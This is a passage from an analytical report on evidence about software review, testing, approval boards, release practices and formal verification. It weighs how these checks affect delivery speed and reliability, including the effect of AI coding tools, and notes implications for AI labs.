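DORA's survey shows that a team can have both speed and stability, but also that stability does not depend on speed. "Stable and methodical" teams, 15 per cent of respondents, work at a deliberate pace and have reliable systems, good products and little burnout. Another 17 per cent, which DORA calls "constrained by process", fit the complaint made by critics of safety process. Their systems are stable, but inefficient procedures use up their effort and their burnout is high. A further 7 per cent deploy rarely and have unstable systems, but still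 make successful products. DORA presents this last group as a warning about "speed without stability", which is inconsistent with its own description of them as slow.

The surveys don't show that speeding up a particular team will make it more reliable. A methodical team might become more reliable with smaller, more frequent releases, or it might become less careful and fail more often. To find out, researchers would have to follow teams as they change pace.

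### AI coding tools

DORA's work on AI partly tests what happens when teams suddenly produce code faster. In 2024 about three-quarters of respondents relied on AI for at least part of their work. DORA estimated that a 25 per cent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2 per cent fall in delivery stability and a smaller, less certain fall of 1.5 per cent in delivery throughput.

This surprised the researchers. The same increase in adoption was associated with 3.4 per cent better code quality, 3.1 per cent faster code review and 1.3 per cent faster approval, and in DORA's earlier surveys improvements like these had gone with better delivery. DORA's main hypothesis is that people with AI tools write more code at once and release it in larger batches. It also suggests that reviews may have become faster because reviewers relied too heavily on AI or trusted its code too much. If so, a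 lab that measured only review speed would see progress while its releases became less reliable.

Stephens interprets the same numbers differently. Most respondents said that AI made them more productive, yet their teams delivered slightly less. This suggests to Stephens that the bottleneck was always putting good code into production, where testing and approval happen, rather than writing it.

By 2025 the result for speed had reversed. Nearly 5,000 people answered the survey that June and July, and teams that used more AI now had higher throughput but still had more instability. Harvey told TechTarget that the gain was "not a huge improvement, but it is decidedly an improvement". DORA had also switched from percentages to standard deviations to measure the effects, so the two years' figures can't be compared directly. Harvey (2025) writes in *DORA 2025* that the loss of stability often happens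 "if your foundation isn't solid". DORA counts good internal platforms, clear workflows and fast feedback as part of that foundation.

The 2025 report illustrates the point about feedback with a trial of AI tools at Adidas, whose digital and e-commerce division has nearly a thousand developers. Teams that could test and release on their own became 20 to 30 per cent more productive. Teams whose software was closely tied to the company's central business system waited longer for feedback and gained little or nothing. This is the company's own account of its pilot, but it is consistent with queueing theory.

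The 2025 survey appears to be DORA's latest annual one, since Harvey (2026) still presented its findings in *AI is an Amplifier*, a talk at a software conference in London. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) is a guide to estimating the financial return on AI tools, with a calculator whose assumptions each company has to adjust. In it, DORA expects most companies to become less productive at first, because developers have to learn the tools and spend time checking code that they don't fully trust, which DORA calls a "verification tax". Testing and change approval then have to grow to handle the extra volume, or the time that developers saved is lost in queues. DORA presents these as expectations to budget for and does not measure how large the drop in productivity will be or how long it will last.

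### What the surveys cannot settle

Every number from DORA's surveys is based on someone's recollection or opinion. An engineer who says that 10 per cent of deployments fail may never have counted them. The same person also describes both the approval process and the team's performance, so someone who is fed up with their employer may mark down both, which makes the two look related when they are not. DORA tries to limit such errors by interviewing people about how they understand the questions and by checking that answers to related questions agree. These precautions make the questions clearer and the scores more consistent, but they cannot correct a respondent who is mistaken about the failure rate. Build logs and incident records have an advantage in measuring that rate.

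The respondents are volunteers, whom DORA found in 2019 through mailing lists, social media and its sponsors' contacts, and asked to pass the survey on. DORA's surveys study DevOps, the movement to join software development with operations, and it acknowledged that its sample probably covered only organisations that already knew about DevOps. It nevertheless gave a margin of error of 3 per cent, which makes sense only for a random sample. By 2024 it was also recruiting through paid panels to reach groups it would otherwise miss. It compared its respondents with the 90,000 or so in a survey by the programmers' website Stack Overflow and found no major discrepancies. But Stack Overflow's respondents are volunteers too, and two samples can match on gender, job and experience without having equally good working habits.

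Reverse causation is a more serious problem for the result on approvals. Companies may trust good teams with lighter approval and impose boards on bad ones. The vicious cycle that DORA itself describes starts with failures, which lead to approvals. Suppose that 20 per cent of releases fail at teams with tangled old code and 10 per cent fail elsewhere. Managers set up approval boards for the teams with tangled code, and the boards halve those teams' failure rate. A survey taken afterwards would find a failure rate of 10 per cent everywhere and no link between approval and failure, even though the boards had reduced failures.

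DORA's model controlled for industry and company size. Controlling for size matters because organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse. But the model didn't account for how often a team had failed before its managers added an approval board, or how much harm its failures could do. Each survey also records a single moment, so DORA can't compare a team's failures before and after it got a board. The link between approval boards and slow delivery is easier to believe than the finding that boards don't prevent failures, because a change that has to wait for a committee takes longer to reach production, whatever led managers to set the committee up.

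DORA argues that companies won't give up profits to serve as a control group, so surveys are often the best evidence available. In 2019 it said readers could interpret the arrows in its model as "predicts", "affects", "drives" or "impacts", even though its method relies on correlations. Its 2024 methodology is more careful. The researchers draw a diagram of what they believe causes what, and use it to decide which other differences between respondents they must adjust for. Their example is the apparent link between eating ice cream and shark attacks, which arises because people eat more ice cream and swim more in hot weather. Adjusting for temperature shows whether any link remains. The method works only if the researchers have thought of the right causes and measured them. DORA defends its causal language by saying that readers want to know what will happen if they act, and it advises them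 to treat its findings as hypotheses, run their own trials and expect different results.

The surveys began at Puppet Labs, which sold software for automating IT operations and so had an obvious interest in a finding that favours automation over committees. DORA later worked independently until Google bought it, and Fowler notes in *State Of Dev Ops Report* that DORA's founders are no longer involved. Google sells cloud computing, and DORA reported in 2019 that elite teams were 24 times more likely than low performers to meet all five of its criteria for using the cloud properly. The web page for DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) offers help from Google Cloud's consultants. Some outside commentary is also connected to Google, which is a client of Stephens's firm, RedMonk, as Stephens discloses. However, DORA reported in 2024 that AI adoption went with worse software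 delivery, even though Google was selling AI tools to the same developers.

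## What experiments on code review and testing found

DORA's surveys cannot show whether approval boards slow teams down or whether slow teams end up with them. An experiment could show this, because researchers assign procedures at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Lucent and Meta have both run experiments on code review during normal work. The evidence on writing tests before code comes partly from experiments and partly from comparisons of teams that chose their own methods.

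### Reviewers and review rounds at Lucent

In the 1990s, a typical release of the software for Lucent's 5ESS telephone switch could require about 1,500 code inspections, each with four or more participants. In these formal peer reviews, reviewers read the code separately, met to agree on a list of defects, and gave the list to the code's author, who made the repairs. Supporters said inspections paid for themselves because a defect costs more to repair the longer it remains. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, called this argument simplistic because it ignores how inspections affect the schedule.

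The experiment followed a team that was writing a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a machine can carry out, for the switch's developers. It lasted 18 months and covered 88 inspections. For each one, a researcher chose at random how many people would review the code (one, two or four) and whether one team or two would do it. If there were two teams, the researcher also chose at random whether the author had to repair the first team's defects before the second team began. The reviewers were picked at random too, mostly from a pool of 11 experienced developers, so that the best ones would not all end up in the same arrangement.

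| Arrangement | Inspections | Median wait for the review meeting | Defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 7 | 10 working days | Fewer than with two reviewers |
| Two reviewers | 26 | 10 | More than with one |
| Four reviewers (Lucent's usual practice) | 13 | 10 | No more than with two |
| Two teams of one, in parallel | 18 | 10 | No more than one team of two |
| Two teams of one, with repairs in between | 5 | 10 | No more than in parallel |
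| Two teams of two, in parallel | 15 | 10 | No more than one team of two or four |
| Two teams of two, with repairs in between | 4 | 20 | No more than in parallel |

"No more" in the table means the researchers found no statistically significant difference. A second reviewer helped, but the third and fourth added hours of work with no measurable benefit, so the researchers suggested that two reviewers could replace the usual four.

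Only one arrangement lengthened the wait. Having two teams of two inspect the code in sequence, with repairs in between, doubled it from ten working days to 20. Scheduling the second inspection caused the delay, according to Porter and Votta in *What Makes Inspections Work?* (1997). Even the ordinary ten days were mostly waiting. Inspections took a median of 22 hours of work per thousand lines of code, or about seven hours, shared among several people, for a typical piece of 300 lines.

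Two teams rarely found the same defects, so repairs between rounds did little to serve their purpose of preventing duplicate work. An AI lab that retrains a model between two rounds of safety tests has a better reason to run them in sequence, because retraining can introduce new faults and users will get the retrained version.

The estimate of a doubled wait comes from only four inspections. The researchers dropped both arrangements with repairs after a few months, partly because code authors felt they were doing twice as much work. In the raw figures, the four slow inspections found more defects than the parallel ones, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers compared inspections from the same period. All four took place early in the project, when inspections of every kind were finding more defects (18 per thousand lines, compared with 10 later).

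The experiment didn't detect a benefit from using four reviewers instead of two, which is puzzling. Each member of a four-person team found about as many defects as each member of a two-person team, and colleagues seldom found the same ones, so the larger teams should have found more in total. Porter and colleagues suspect that the larger teams dismissed some real defects in their meetings. The experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit by chance, because there were only 13 four-person inspections and the results varied widely. Because every piece of new code had some kind of inspection, the experiment can't show whether inspection saved time overall.

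*Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) examined how far the code and the people involved explained the variation in defects found. The size and purpose of the code and the identity of its reviewers explained about half of it, while the number and order of reviewers and teams explained 3 per cent. Who reviews the code, and how, seems to matter much more than the number of rounds.

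Other experiments by the same group support this. In one, 48 graduate students and 21 professional developers looked for defects in software specifications. Reviewers with step-by-step instructions for finding a particular kind of defect found more than reviewers with a general checklist, who did no better than reviewers with no guidance. In another experiment, people who read a document twice on their own found more defects than people who read it once and then held a meeting. Lucent then tested a web-based system that replaced the meeting with shared comments and let authors start repairs immediately. Porter and Votta reported early results in which inspections took about 25 per cent less time and found apparently just as many defects.

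Only 18 per cent of the issues that Lucent's reviewers recorded at meetings were defects that affected how the program worked. Another 60 per cent concerned style or readability, and 22 per cent led to no change. Many of these issues did not need an expert, and the researchers suggested leaving them to automated tools or coding standards so that reviewers could look for serious faults.

### Overdue reviews at Meta

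Meta no longer holds formal meetings to review code, but an engineer still can't put a change into production until a colleague has approved it. Most engineers were satisfied with how long reviews took, but dissatisfaction was closely linked to the slowest quarter of their reviews, which took more than a day. According to Meta (2022), slow reviews also let code go out of date and force its author to switch back from other work.

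*Using Nudges to Accelerate Code Reviews at Scale* describes Meta researchers' remedy for slow code reviews and reports a trial with more than 30,000 engineers. If nobody had acted on a change for 24 hours, a program sent a reminder to the reviewers most likely to respond. *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges*, a summary in DX's newsletter, adds that the trial ran for 28 days and that about 15,000 engineers were in the group with reminders and 16,000 in the comparison group. The researchers kept engineers who often reviewed one another's code in the same group, because otherwise a reminder to one engineer could have sped up the work of a colleague in the comparison group.

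*Using Nudges to Accelerate Code Reviews at Scale* (2022) reports that average time in review fell by 6.8 per cent with reminders. The time to a reviewer's first response fell by 9.9 per cent, and the share of changes that took more than three days to close fell by about 12 per cent. The drop in average review time was only just statistically significant by the usual test (p = 0.049), while the other two results were clearer.

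Reminders might have led people to approve changes without reading them properly, so the researchers measured how long reviewers spent looking at the code. They found no significant change. This suggests that the reminders didn't cause rushed reviews, but reading time is a weak substitute for counting the defects reviewers caught or missed.

Meta's researchers have since tested other ways to shorten the wait. Code authors often send a change to a whole team, and each member may assume that someone else will review it. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 12,500 code authors in which software picked one suitable reviewer for each of these changes. Time in review fell by 11.6 per cent, with no sign that reviewers rushed. An AI lab could try this with its own reviews with very little effort and without removing a check.

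Two other trials in the paper did not shorten reviews. One tested software that suggested more suitable reviewers and displayed their names faster. Code authors accepted its suggestions 27 per cent more often, but review time did not fall. The other trial steered work away from the busiest reviewers. Queueing theory would predict some benefit from spreading the work, but code authors often passed over the less busy person at the top of the list and chose someone with more experience. Rigby and colleagues warn that tests on past data can be a misleading guide to how a tool will perform in use.

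### Writing the tests first

In test-driven development, a programmer writes a small automated test that fails, writes just enough code to pass it, and repeats the cycle every few minutes. This mainly takes the programmer's own time, since nobody has to wait for a colleague.

The most favourable evidence for test-driven development comes from a 2008 study by Nagappan, Maximilien, Bhat and Williams, which compared three teams at Microsoft and one at IBM with similar teams that did not use the method. Kelly's *study on benefits of tdd* reproduces the figures. Before release, the IBM team had 61 per cent as many defects per line of code as its comparison team, and the Microsoft teams working on Windows, MSN and Visual Studio had 38, 24 and 9 per cent as many as theirs. The teams estimated that initial development took 15 to 35 per cent longer.

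Writing tests first saves time overall only if repairing the defects it prevents would have taken longer than the extra development work. Suppose a project would take 1,000 hours and leave 50 defects to repair. If writing tests first adds 250 hours and prevents 30 of the defects, it saves time only if those 30 would have taken an average of more than eight hours and 20 minutes each to repair. The estimates of 15 to 35 per cent cover initial development, so they don't show whether writing tests first saves time once repairs are included.

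According to InfoQ's *TDD Improves Quality* (2009), the two teams in each pair worked on the same product under the same senior manager, using the same languages and technologies. The researchers chose the pairs afterwards, so the teams did not know they would be studied. But the teams were not randomly assigned to the method. Aranda (2012), in *Realizing quality improvement through test driven development*, considers the study one of the stronger ones on the subject but points out that the Microsoft teams had decided as a group to write tests first, and nobody enforced it. Teams that volunteer for extra testing may already be more careful than others, and teams ordered to do it might do only the minimum.

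IBM's other results are similar. In *Assessing Test-Driven Development at IBM*, Maximilien and Williams report about half the defect rate of a comparable earlier system, with little loss of productivity. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Use of a Test-Driven Development Practice*, Sanchez, Williams and Maximilien followed an IBM team through ten releases in five years and found that the improvement lasted, so a short burst of enthusiasm is an unlikely explanation. However, the three results are not independent, because Maximilien, who worked at IBM, and Williams also helped write the 2008 study.

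The benefit is smaller across a wider range of studies. Rafique and Misic, in *The Effects of Test-Driven Development on External Quality and Productivity*, combined 27 studies and found a small improvement in quality and little or no effect on productivity. The quality gain and the productivity loss were both much larger in industrial studies than in academic ones.

At least two things could explain the difference. Quality improved more on larger tasks, so short classroom exercises may understate what the method does for a real product. Or the industrial results may be too favourable because, as at Microsoft, the teams selected themselves. The productivity loss in industry is easier to accept, since self-selection would not obviously make keen teams work more slowly.

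Whether developers write tests before or after the code may also matter less than how much they test. Productivity fell further in studies where the test-first group put much more effort into testing than the comparison group did. In the academic studies, that extra effort was also associated with a larger gain in quality. A series of 12 experiments in companies and universities compared two groups that both worked in small steps, one writing each test before the code and the other just after it. Developers new to test-driven development produced slightly better code when they wrote the tests afterwards. The choice of programming task affected quality far more than the order did. If small steps and plenty of tests provide most of the benefit, a team can get that benefit without a strict rule about which comes first.

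The experiments are also hard to compare. *Relevant information in TDD experiment reporting* (2024) finds that researchers in this field do not specify how they measured "quality". Some of the disagreement between experiments may therefore come from their measurements rather than from TDD itself.

### Extra review for the riskiest changes

Meta has also used AI to decide which code changes people should review more closely. A language model trained on the company's past changes estimates how likely a new one is to cause an incident in production, and Meta also uses this score in its release rules. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (2026), Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues tested the effect of adding a reviewer to the riskiest 5 per cent of changes. They say they know of no earlier industry study that rigorously tested such a scheme in a large organisation.

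The trial covered 15,794 changes over five weeks, and a random half got the new procedure. Software assigned the additional reviewer. Authors saw a warning if they tried to add a change to the shared code without approval from that reviewer or another recommended one. They could still go ahead after giving a reason, so the procedure was weaker than mandatory approval.

| Measure | Difference with the new procedure |
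|---|---|
| Reviewers' comments | +6.2% |
| Versions of each change | +4.9% |
| Share of changes abandoned | +13.1% |
| Share whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold | +9.6% |
| Time from first publication to completion | +0.45% |

The 0.45 per cent delay adds only 13 minutes to a change that would otherwise take two days. The other 95 per cent of changes went through review as usual, so the average delay across all changes was even smaller.

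The benefit is much less certain than the delay. The researchers did not count incidents and acknowledge that lower risk scores may not mean fewer of them. An author who knows a change has a high score can rework it until the score falls, without necessarily making the code safer. The trial also combined the warning with the additional reviewer, so it can't show which of the two changed people's behaviour.

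In a second trial, on 5,372 high-risk changes, Paraspatki and colleagues used the same procedure but chose the additional reviewer with a model that gave more weight to experience with the code and its author. These reviewers made about 10 per cent more comments and approved about 8 per cent more changes. Neither the delay nor the share of changes that ended below the high-risk threshold increased significantly.

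In these trials, people did the reviewing and AI directed their attention. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI took over much of the reviewing, and reversals did not rise. But AI review was not randomly assigned, so something else may have kept reversals down.

### Better-placed checks and rare failures

More checking helped in some of these studies, most clearly when Lucent went from one reviewer to two. Beyond that, directing the checking better helped more than adding to it. Reviewers found more problems when they had specific instructions, and changes moved faster when a named person was responsible for each review. Extra scrutiny caused little delay when Meta reserved it for the riskiest changes. Lucent's second round of review after repairs was the only addition that clearly lengthened the wait, and it also needed the most coordination between people.

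None of the trials compared peer review with an approval board, so DORA's finding on external approval still depends on surveys. The trials do make part of that finding more plausible. Scheduling one more meeting among colleagues added two weeks at Lucent, so a committee that meets once a month could easily add more.

The trials provide almost no evidence about severe failures. Lucent's researchers counted trivial and dangerous defects equally, and noted that a method that finds fewer but more serious defects might be preferable. Even a trial that recorded severity would need to be very large. If one change in 10,000 causes a severe failure and a new check would halve that rate, a trial would need about 470,000 changes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Meta's trial of additional reviewers had fewer than 8,000 in each group, and at the same pace the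 larger trial would take almost six years. An AI lab that releases a few models a year could not run such a trial on its releases.

A lab could instead plant severe faults and count how many each procedure catches. If the planted faults resemble real ones, this gives an estimate of the share of failures that a check would catch, which is one of the numbers in the break-even condition. The lab would still have to estimate how often such failures would occur without the check.

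## What the records of software projects show

Meta's trials lasted a few weeks each, while company records can cover a decade, long enough to compare whole schedules and count serious failures. But nobody assigned the procedures at random, so it is easy to mistake some other change at the company for an effect of its process.

### A stricter process at one firm

*Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) compares 30 software products from one large IT firm to estimate how much time and effort a stricter process adds and how much it saves. An earlier paper, *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998), describes the setting. Between 1984 and 1996, one division of the firm wrote 3.5 million lines of code for a system that plans the supply of materials, and it kept tightening its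 procedures during that time.

The researchers rated the procedures on the Capability Maturity Model, a five-level scale from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. At level 1, teams improvise and depend on talented individuals. By level 3, an organisation has a standard written process that its projects follow. At level 5, the organisation measures how well the process works and uses the results to improve it.

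A more mature process can directly increase the time people spend on plans, reviews and records, and indirectly reduce the time they spend on rework, because they make fewer defects. Harter and colleagues estimated the two effects separately. The direct effect increased effort, but the reduction from better quality was larger, so both effort and cycle time (how long a product took to develop) fell overall.

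The 1998 paper gives early estimates of how much better quality saved. If two products had equally mature processes and were alike in size and in how clear their requirements were, 1 per cent higher quality went with 0.45 per cent less cycle time and 0.61 per cent less effort. The researchers judged quality by the defects found in testing. The equations use logarithms, so when quality doubles,

cycle time is multiplied by 2^−0.45 ≈ 0.73, and effort by 2^−0.61 ≈ 0.66.

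If a product would take 20 months and 400 person-months of work, doubling its quality would cut this to 14.6 months and 262 person-months. If the new procedures added 20 per cent to both, the project would take 17.6 months and 314 person-months, still less than originally planned. The procedures would have to add 37 per cent to the schedule, or 53 per cent to the work, to cancel the saving.

Each round of improvement raised quality by less than the one before. A firm that keeps adding procedures will therefore eventually add one that costs more than it saves, even if the early ones saved much more than they cost. The 1998 paper also found that better quality saved proportionally more in supporting work, such as management and quality assurance, than in development. Senior managers got involved when things went wrong, and their time was expensive. A lab that counted only engineers' hours would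 underestimate how much its checks save.

Customers found fewer defects when testing products built with a mature process, mainly because those products had fewer defects before the tests began. Harter and colleagues concluded that a firm can't "test" quality into a finished product. For an AI lab, this is a reason to prefer checks on training data and reward design to extra evaluations of the finished model, though the lab may still need evaluations to decide whether to release it.

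The study covered only thirty products from one firm, and maturity rose over the same 12 years in which tools improved and staff got to know the system. The researchers controlled for product size and complexity, but experience could have produced some of the gain. The maturity rating also combines dozens of practices, so the study can't show which ones saved time and which the firm could have dropped.

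*Quantifying the effects of process improvement on effort* (Clark, 2000) used 161 projects to separate the effect of process maturity from other influences and found that moving up one maturity level can reduce development effort by 4 to 11 per cent. Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects at four organisations that had all reached level 5, the highest, and found that most factors thought to affect effort, quality and cycle time had less influence on these projects. That would make schedules easier to predict, which would help a lab even if the average project were no shorter.

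### Small releases, and where they did not help

Maturity ratings come from an era of long projects and yearly releases. Many internet companies now practise continuous deployment, in which they put small changes into production as soon as the changes pass their checks, often many times a day. *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) examines six years of Facebook's records. The engineering staff grew 20-fold and the code 50-fold, yet output per engineer held steady. The number of critical incidents caused by deployments stayed about the same even as deployments multiplied. The practice also worked at OANDA, a currency-trading company, where a fault can lose customers money.

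The study measured output in lines of code, which are a poor guide to useful work, and three of the paper's six authors worked at the two companies. The study also had no comparison with a similar company that grew as fast but released more slowly. Still, the record does refute the claim that frequent deployment must make a growing product less reliable.

Facebook made each release smaller and easier to check. By 2016 its engineers were adding more than 1,000 changes a day to the shared code, and a weekly release could contain 10,000 of them. According to Facebook, coordinating these releases took so much manual work that the process could not keep up. In April 2016 the company began moving its website to near-continuous release. A new version went to employees, then to 2 per cent of the servers that ran the site, and then to the rest. Engineers could stop the release at either of the first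 two stages if something broke, so most users never saw the worst faults.

Evidence from financial firms also supports small releases. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, analysed more than a million technology changes at these firms in *Implementing Technology Change* (2021). Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates, and major changes were about twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident. The FCA also linked modern systems to success, so firms with frequent releases may have done better partly because their software was easier to change. Most firms released changes to their core systems very rarely, according to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

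Firefox is a more mixed case. In 2011 Mozilla went from releasing a new version roughly once a year to releasing one every six weeks. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) compared the versions before and after the switch. With the faster schedule, users did not report significantly more bugs after a release, and developers fixed bugs faster. But crashes tended to happen sooner after the user opened the browser.

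Automated checks don't always make delivery faster either. In continuous integration, developers frequently merge their work into the shared code, and an automated system builds and tests each change. *Studying the Impact of Adopting Continuous Integration on the Delivery Time of Pull Requests* (Bernardo, da Costa and Kulesza, 2018) compared 87 open-source projects before and after they adopted the practice. Merged changes reached users faster after adoption in only 51.3 per cent of the projects.

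The main reason was that many projects received far more proposed changes for each release after adopting the practice. Test runs also don't affect the release date. If a project publishes a new version every three months, users can wait 12 weeks for a change that passed its tests in ten minutes.

### Approval boards and code freezes

The FCA's records include the decisions of change advisory boards, which DORA could study only through surveys. The boards approved more than 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none in 2019. The FCA said this "raises questions over the effectiveness" of the boards as a safeguard.

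A high approval rate is weaker evidence of lax review than it looks. If three major changes in 100 would cause an incident, a board that caught all three would still approve 97 per cent. A board that rejected 10 per cent would be rejecting at least seven good changes for every three bad ones. To judge a board, the FCA would need to know how many of the rejected changes would have failed, and nobody can observe that because those changes never go live.

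Boards that rejected nothing all year are harder to defend. They may still have done some good, because a team that expects hard questions may prepare better, or withdraw or postpone a weak proposal. If they had no such effect, they only took up time. But the FCA also found that firms with well-established governance had higher success rates.

Getting a change approved can take considerable time. Team Topologies quotes a manager at the bank Morgan Stanley whose colleague had recorded what it took to get one line of code into production: three tickets in the task-tracking system, a change ticket and 81 steps to prepare the paperwork and have it approved. This is one engineer's experience, and the passage's main author runs a company that sells change-tracking software. Still, the 81 steps would have been much the same for 1,000 lines as for one, which encourages engineers to submit changes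 in large batches.

A code freeze is even less selective than a board. It bars all changes to production during a holiday or major event, when a failure would do unusual damage. The freeze prevents every failure that a new change could cause, but it also delays the many harmless changes, and a large backlog goes out when it ends.

Meta has replaced many of its code freezes with risk scores, the same kind of prediction it uses to assign additional reviewers. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tested these scores on past changes that had caused serious incidents. Holding back the 5 per cent of changes that a simple statistical model rated riskiest would have stopped 18.7 per cent of the incidents, and holding back the riskiest half would have stopped 84.6 per cent. With a language model trained for the task, holding back the riskiest 5 per cent would have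 stopped about 26 per cent of the incidents, 1.4 times as many as with the simple model.

Meta can vary the cut-off, for example from 5 per cent on an ordinary weekend to 50 per cent during a major event. It reports that in one such period in 2024 its engineers added more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with little effect on production. But even the strictest of these settings misses some serious incidents that a full freeze would prevent. Missing an incident matters little if engineers can end the outage within an hour, but much more if the harm is irreversible.

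Building a risk score also requires data on past failures, and Meta has plenty of outages to use. AI labs could build a similar score for changes to servers and classifiers, but not yet for catastrophic misuse of a new model, because they have few or no examples of the disasters they most want to prevent.

### When software has to be right first time

Some industries accept slow development because a failure could kill people. Aircraft makers follow the DO-178C standard, which sorts software into five levels according to the harm a failure could cause. The highest level is for software whose failure could crash the aircraft. Developers must meet 71 objectives at that level, and someone independent must check 30 of them. The second-lowest level has 26 objectives, and the lowest has none.

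The tests at the highest level are particularly laborious. For each decision in the code, the developer must show that every condition can change the outcome by itself. If a valve opens when the pressure is high and at least one of two sensors agrees, the decision has three conditions and needs at least four tests. A flight-control program contains thousands of decisions. After any later change, the developer has to work out what it could affect and repeat the relevant checks, so even a small repair takes a lot of work. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to combine repairs into occasional large updates, the opposite of Facebook's approach.

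A mathematical proof can give even stronger assurance. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, and seL4 was the first general-purpose one with a computer-checked proof that its code does exactly what its specification requires. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that the proof took about 20 person-years, compared with a little over two to design and write the kernel. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, so at the same rate a proof for a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years.

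Nearly half of the 20 person-years went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The team thought a second kernel of the same kind would take about six person-years to verify. The proof would still take most of that project's effort, and developers would have to repair it whenever they changed the code. The first proof took more time than it could plausibly have saved on rework. The case for the proof was that some systems, such as those in aircraft or weapons, need a kernel that nobody can break into.

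Amazon gets some of the benefit with much less effort by proving less. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) describes how engineers at Amazon's cloud-computing business write a short model of a design before they build it. Software then explores the different orders in which messages could arrive and machines could fail, looking for one that breaks a rule, such as by losing a customer's data. This finds design faults while they are still easy to correct, but it doesn't guarantee that the final code follows the design.

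Formal methods have also made Amazon's systems faster. Engineers working on its Aurora database wanted to cut the number of messages needed to save data across several machines. A mistake could have corrupted customers' records, and ordinary tests might not have revealed it. The engineers used a formal model to check the new design and reduced the communication from two network round trips to one and a half. Without the model, they might not have dared to make the change. A proof also helped Amazon release a faster version of a widely used encryption routine. Amazon's own engineers chose these successes, and they don't report how much time the company spent on models that found nothing.

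AI may now be making proofs much easier to produce. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Claude sometimes had to fix a bug before the proof would work. A small, trusted program checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the AI and no expert has to read every line.

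These proofs cover much less than seL4's. One of them shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error if they do one thing at a time and their input stays under a set size. A program without memory errors can still give wrong answers. Someone also has to check that the proof covers the right property, which may become the new bottleneck. But if such proofs take a few days of computing instead of years of expert work, many security checks that used to be far too slow could meet the break-even condition.

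A lab could use formal verification on the software that controls access to a model's weights or limits what an AI agent can do on a company's computers. Proving that the model itself is harmless is a different problem. The seL4 team could compare its code with a precise description of correct behaviour, but nobody has such a description of a helpful and honest answer to every question a person might ask.

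### What happened when AI wrote the code

AI tools have suddenly increased the amount of code that thousands of companies produce, and the companies' records show how well existing checks work under the increase. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data on 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 to compare those that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. The data came from a company that analyses engineers' activity, and covered everything from code changes to finished tasks.

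After firms adopted AI agents, which can carry out programming tasks largely on their own, lines of code rose by 30 per cent and proposed changes by 23 per cent. Finished work did not rise significantly, whether the researchers counted tasks that had reached production or whole projects. Their estimates rule out a gain of more than 12 per cent. The tasks did not appear to get bigger, so larger tasks don't explain the result.

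Chen and Stratton trace the gap to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Removing review may get more changes into production, but the increase in revisions suggests that more of them would be faulty. The study assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed alike. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depended largely on how long security and legal approval took, which is plausible, although a firm with slow approval may be slow in other ways.

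CircleCI, which sells software teams tools that run automated builds and tests, has more recent figures. It uses its reports to promote these tools, so it has an interest in the conclusion that testing is the bottleneck. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery*, published in February 2026, analysed 28.7 million test runs from September 2025. It distinguishes between feature branches, which are separate copies of the code where developers try out changes, and the main branch, from which a team normally releases its product.

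| Teams, ranked by activity | Change in runs on feature branches over a year | Change in runs on the main branch |
|---|---|---|
| Median | +15% | −7% |
| Top 10% | +49% | +1% |
| Top 5% | +85% | +26% |

The typical team was starting more work and finishing less. On the main branch, 70.8 per cent of runs succeeded, the lowest share in more than five years. After a failed run on any branch, the typical team took 72 minutes to get back to a working version, 13 per cent longer than the year before. CircleCI calculates that for a team adding five changes a day, a fall in the success rate from 90 to 70 per cent means one more failure a day. If each failure takes an hour to fix, that adds up to 250 hours a year.

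A failed run often means that a test caught a fault before it reached customers, so CircleCI's figures are weak evidence of how reliable the finished products were. They also don't count releases. Bowley points out in *More code, less delivery* that runs in the top 5 per cent group took an average of six seconds, which is very short for a serious set of tests. Some of the apparent top performers may simply run many trivial jobs. CircleCI blames AI for the trend, but its records show when tests ran and whether they passed, not who or what wrote the code.

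The problem has since eased. CircleCI's *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026) shows that the success rate on the main branch was back up to 76.7 per cent in March 2026, and that the typical team's main-branch activity was level with the year before. By August, success rates had recovered further from their low and teams were repairing broken main branches sooner, even though they were running more checks each time. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, in CircleCI's newsletter Confident Commit (2026), adds that the number of jobs active on a typical day had grown since the first quarter by 40 per cent on feature branches and 17 per cent on the main branch. The median job on the main branch still ran about 1.7 times a day.

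So teams recovered despite heavier checking, but the typical team did not deliver more when it had fewer failures. The newsletter suggests that developers used AI to start more tasks and then had to divide their attention among them. Delays in human review could produce the same pattern, since a build tool doesn't record how long a change waits for a colleague.

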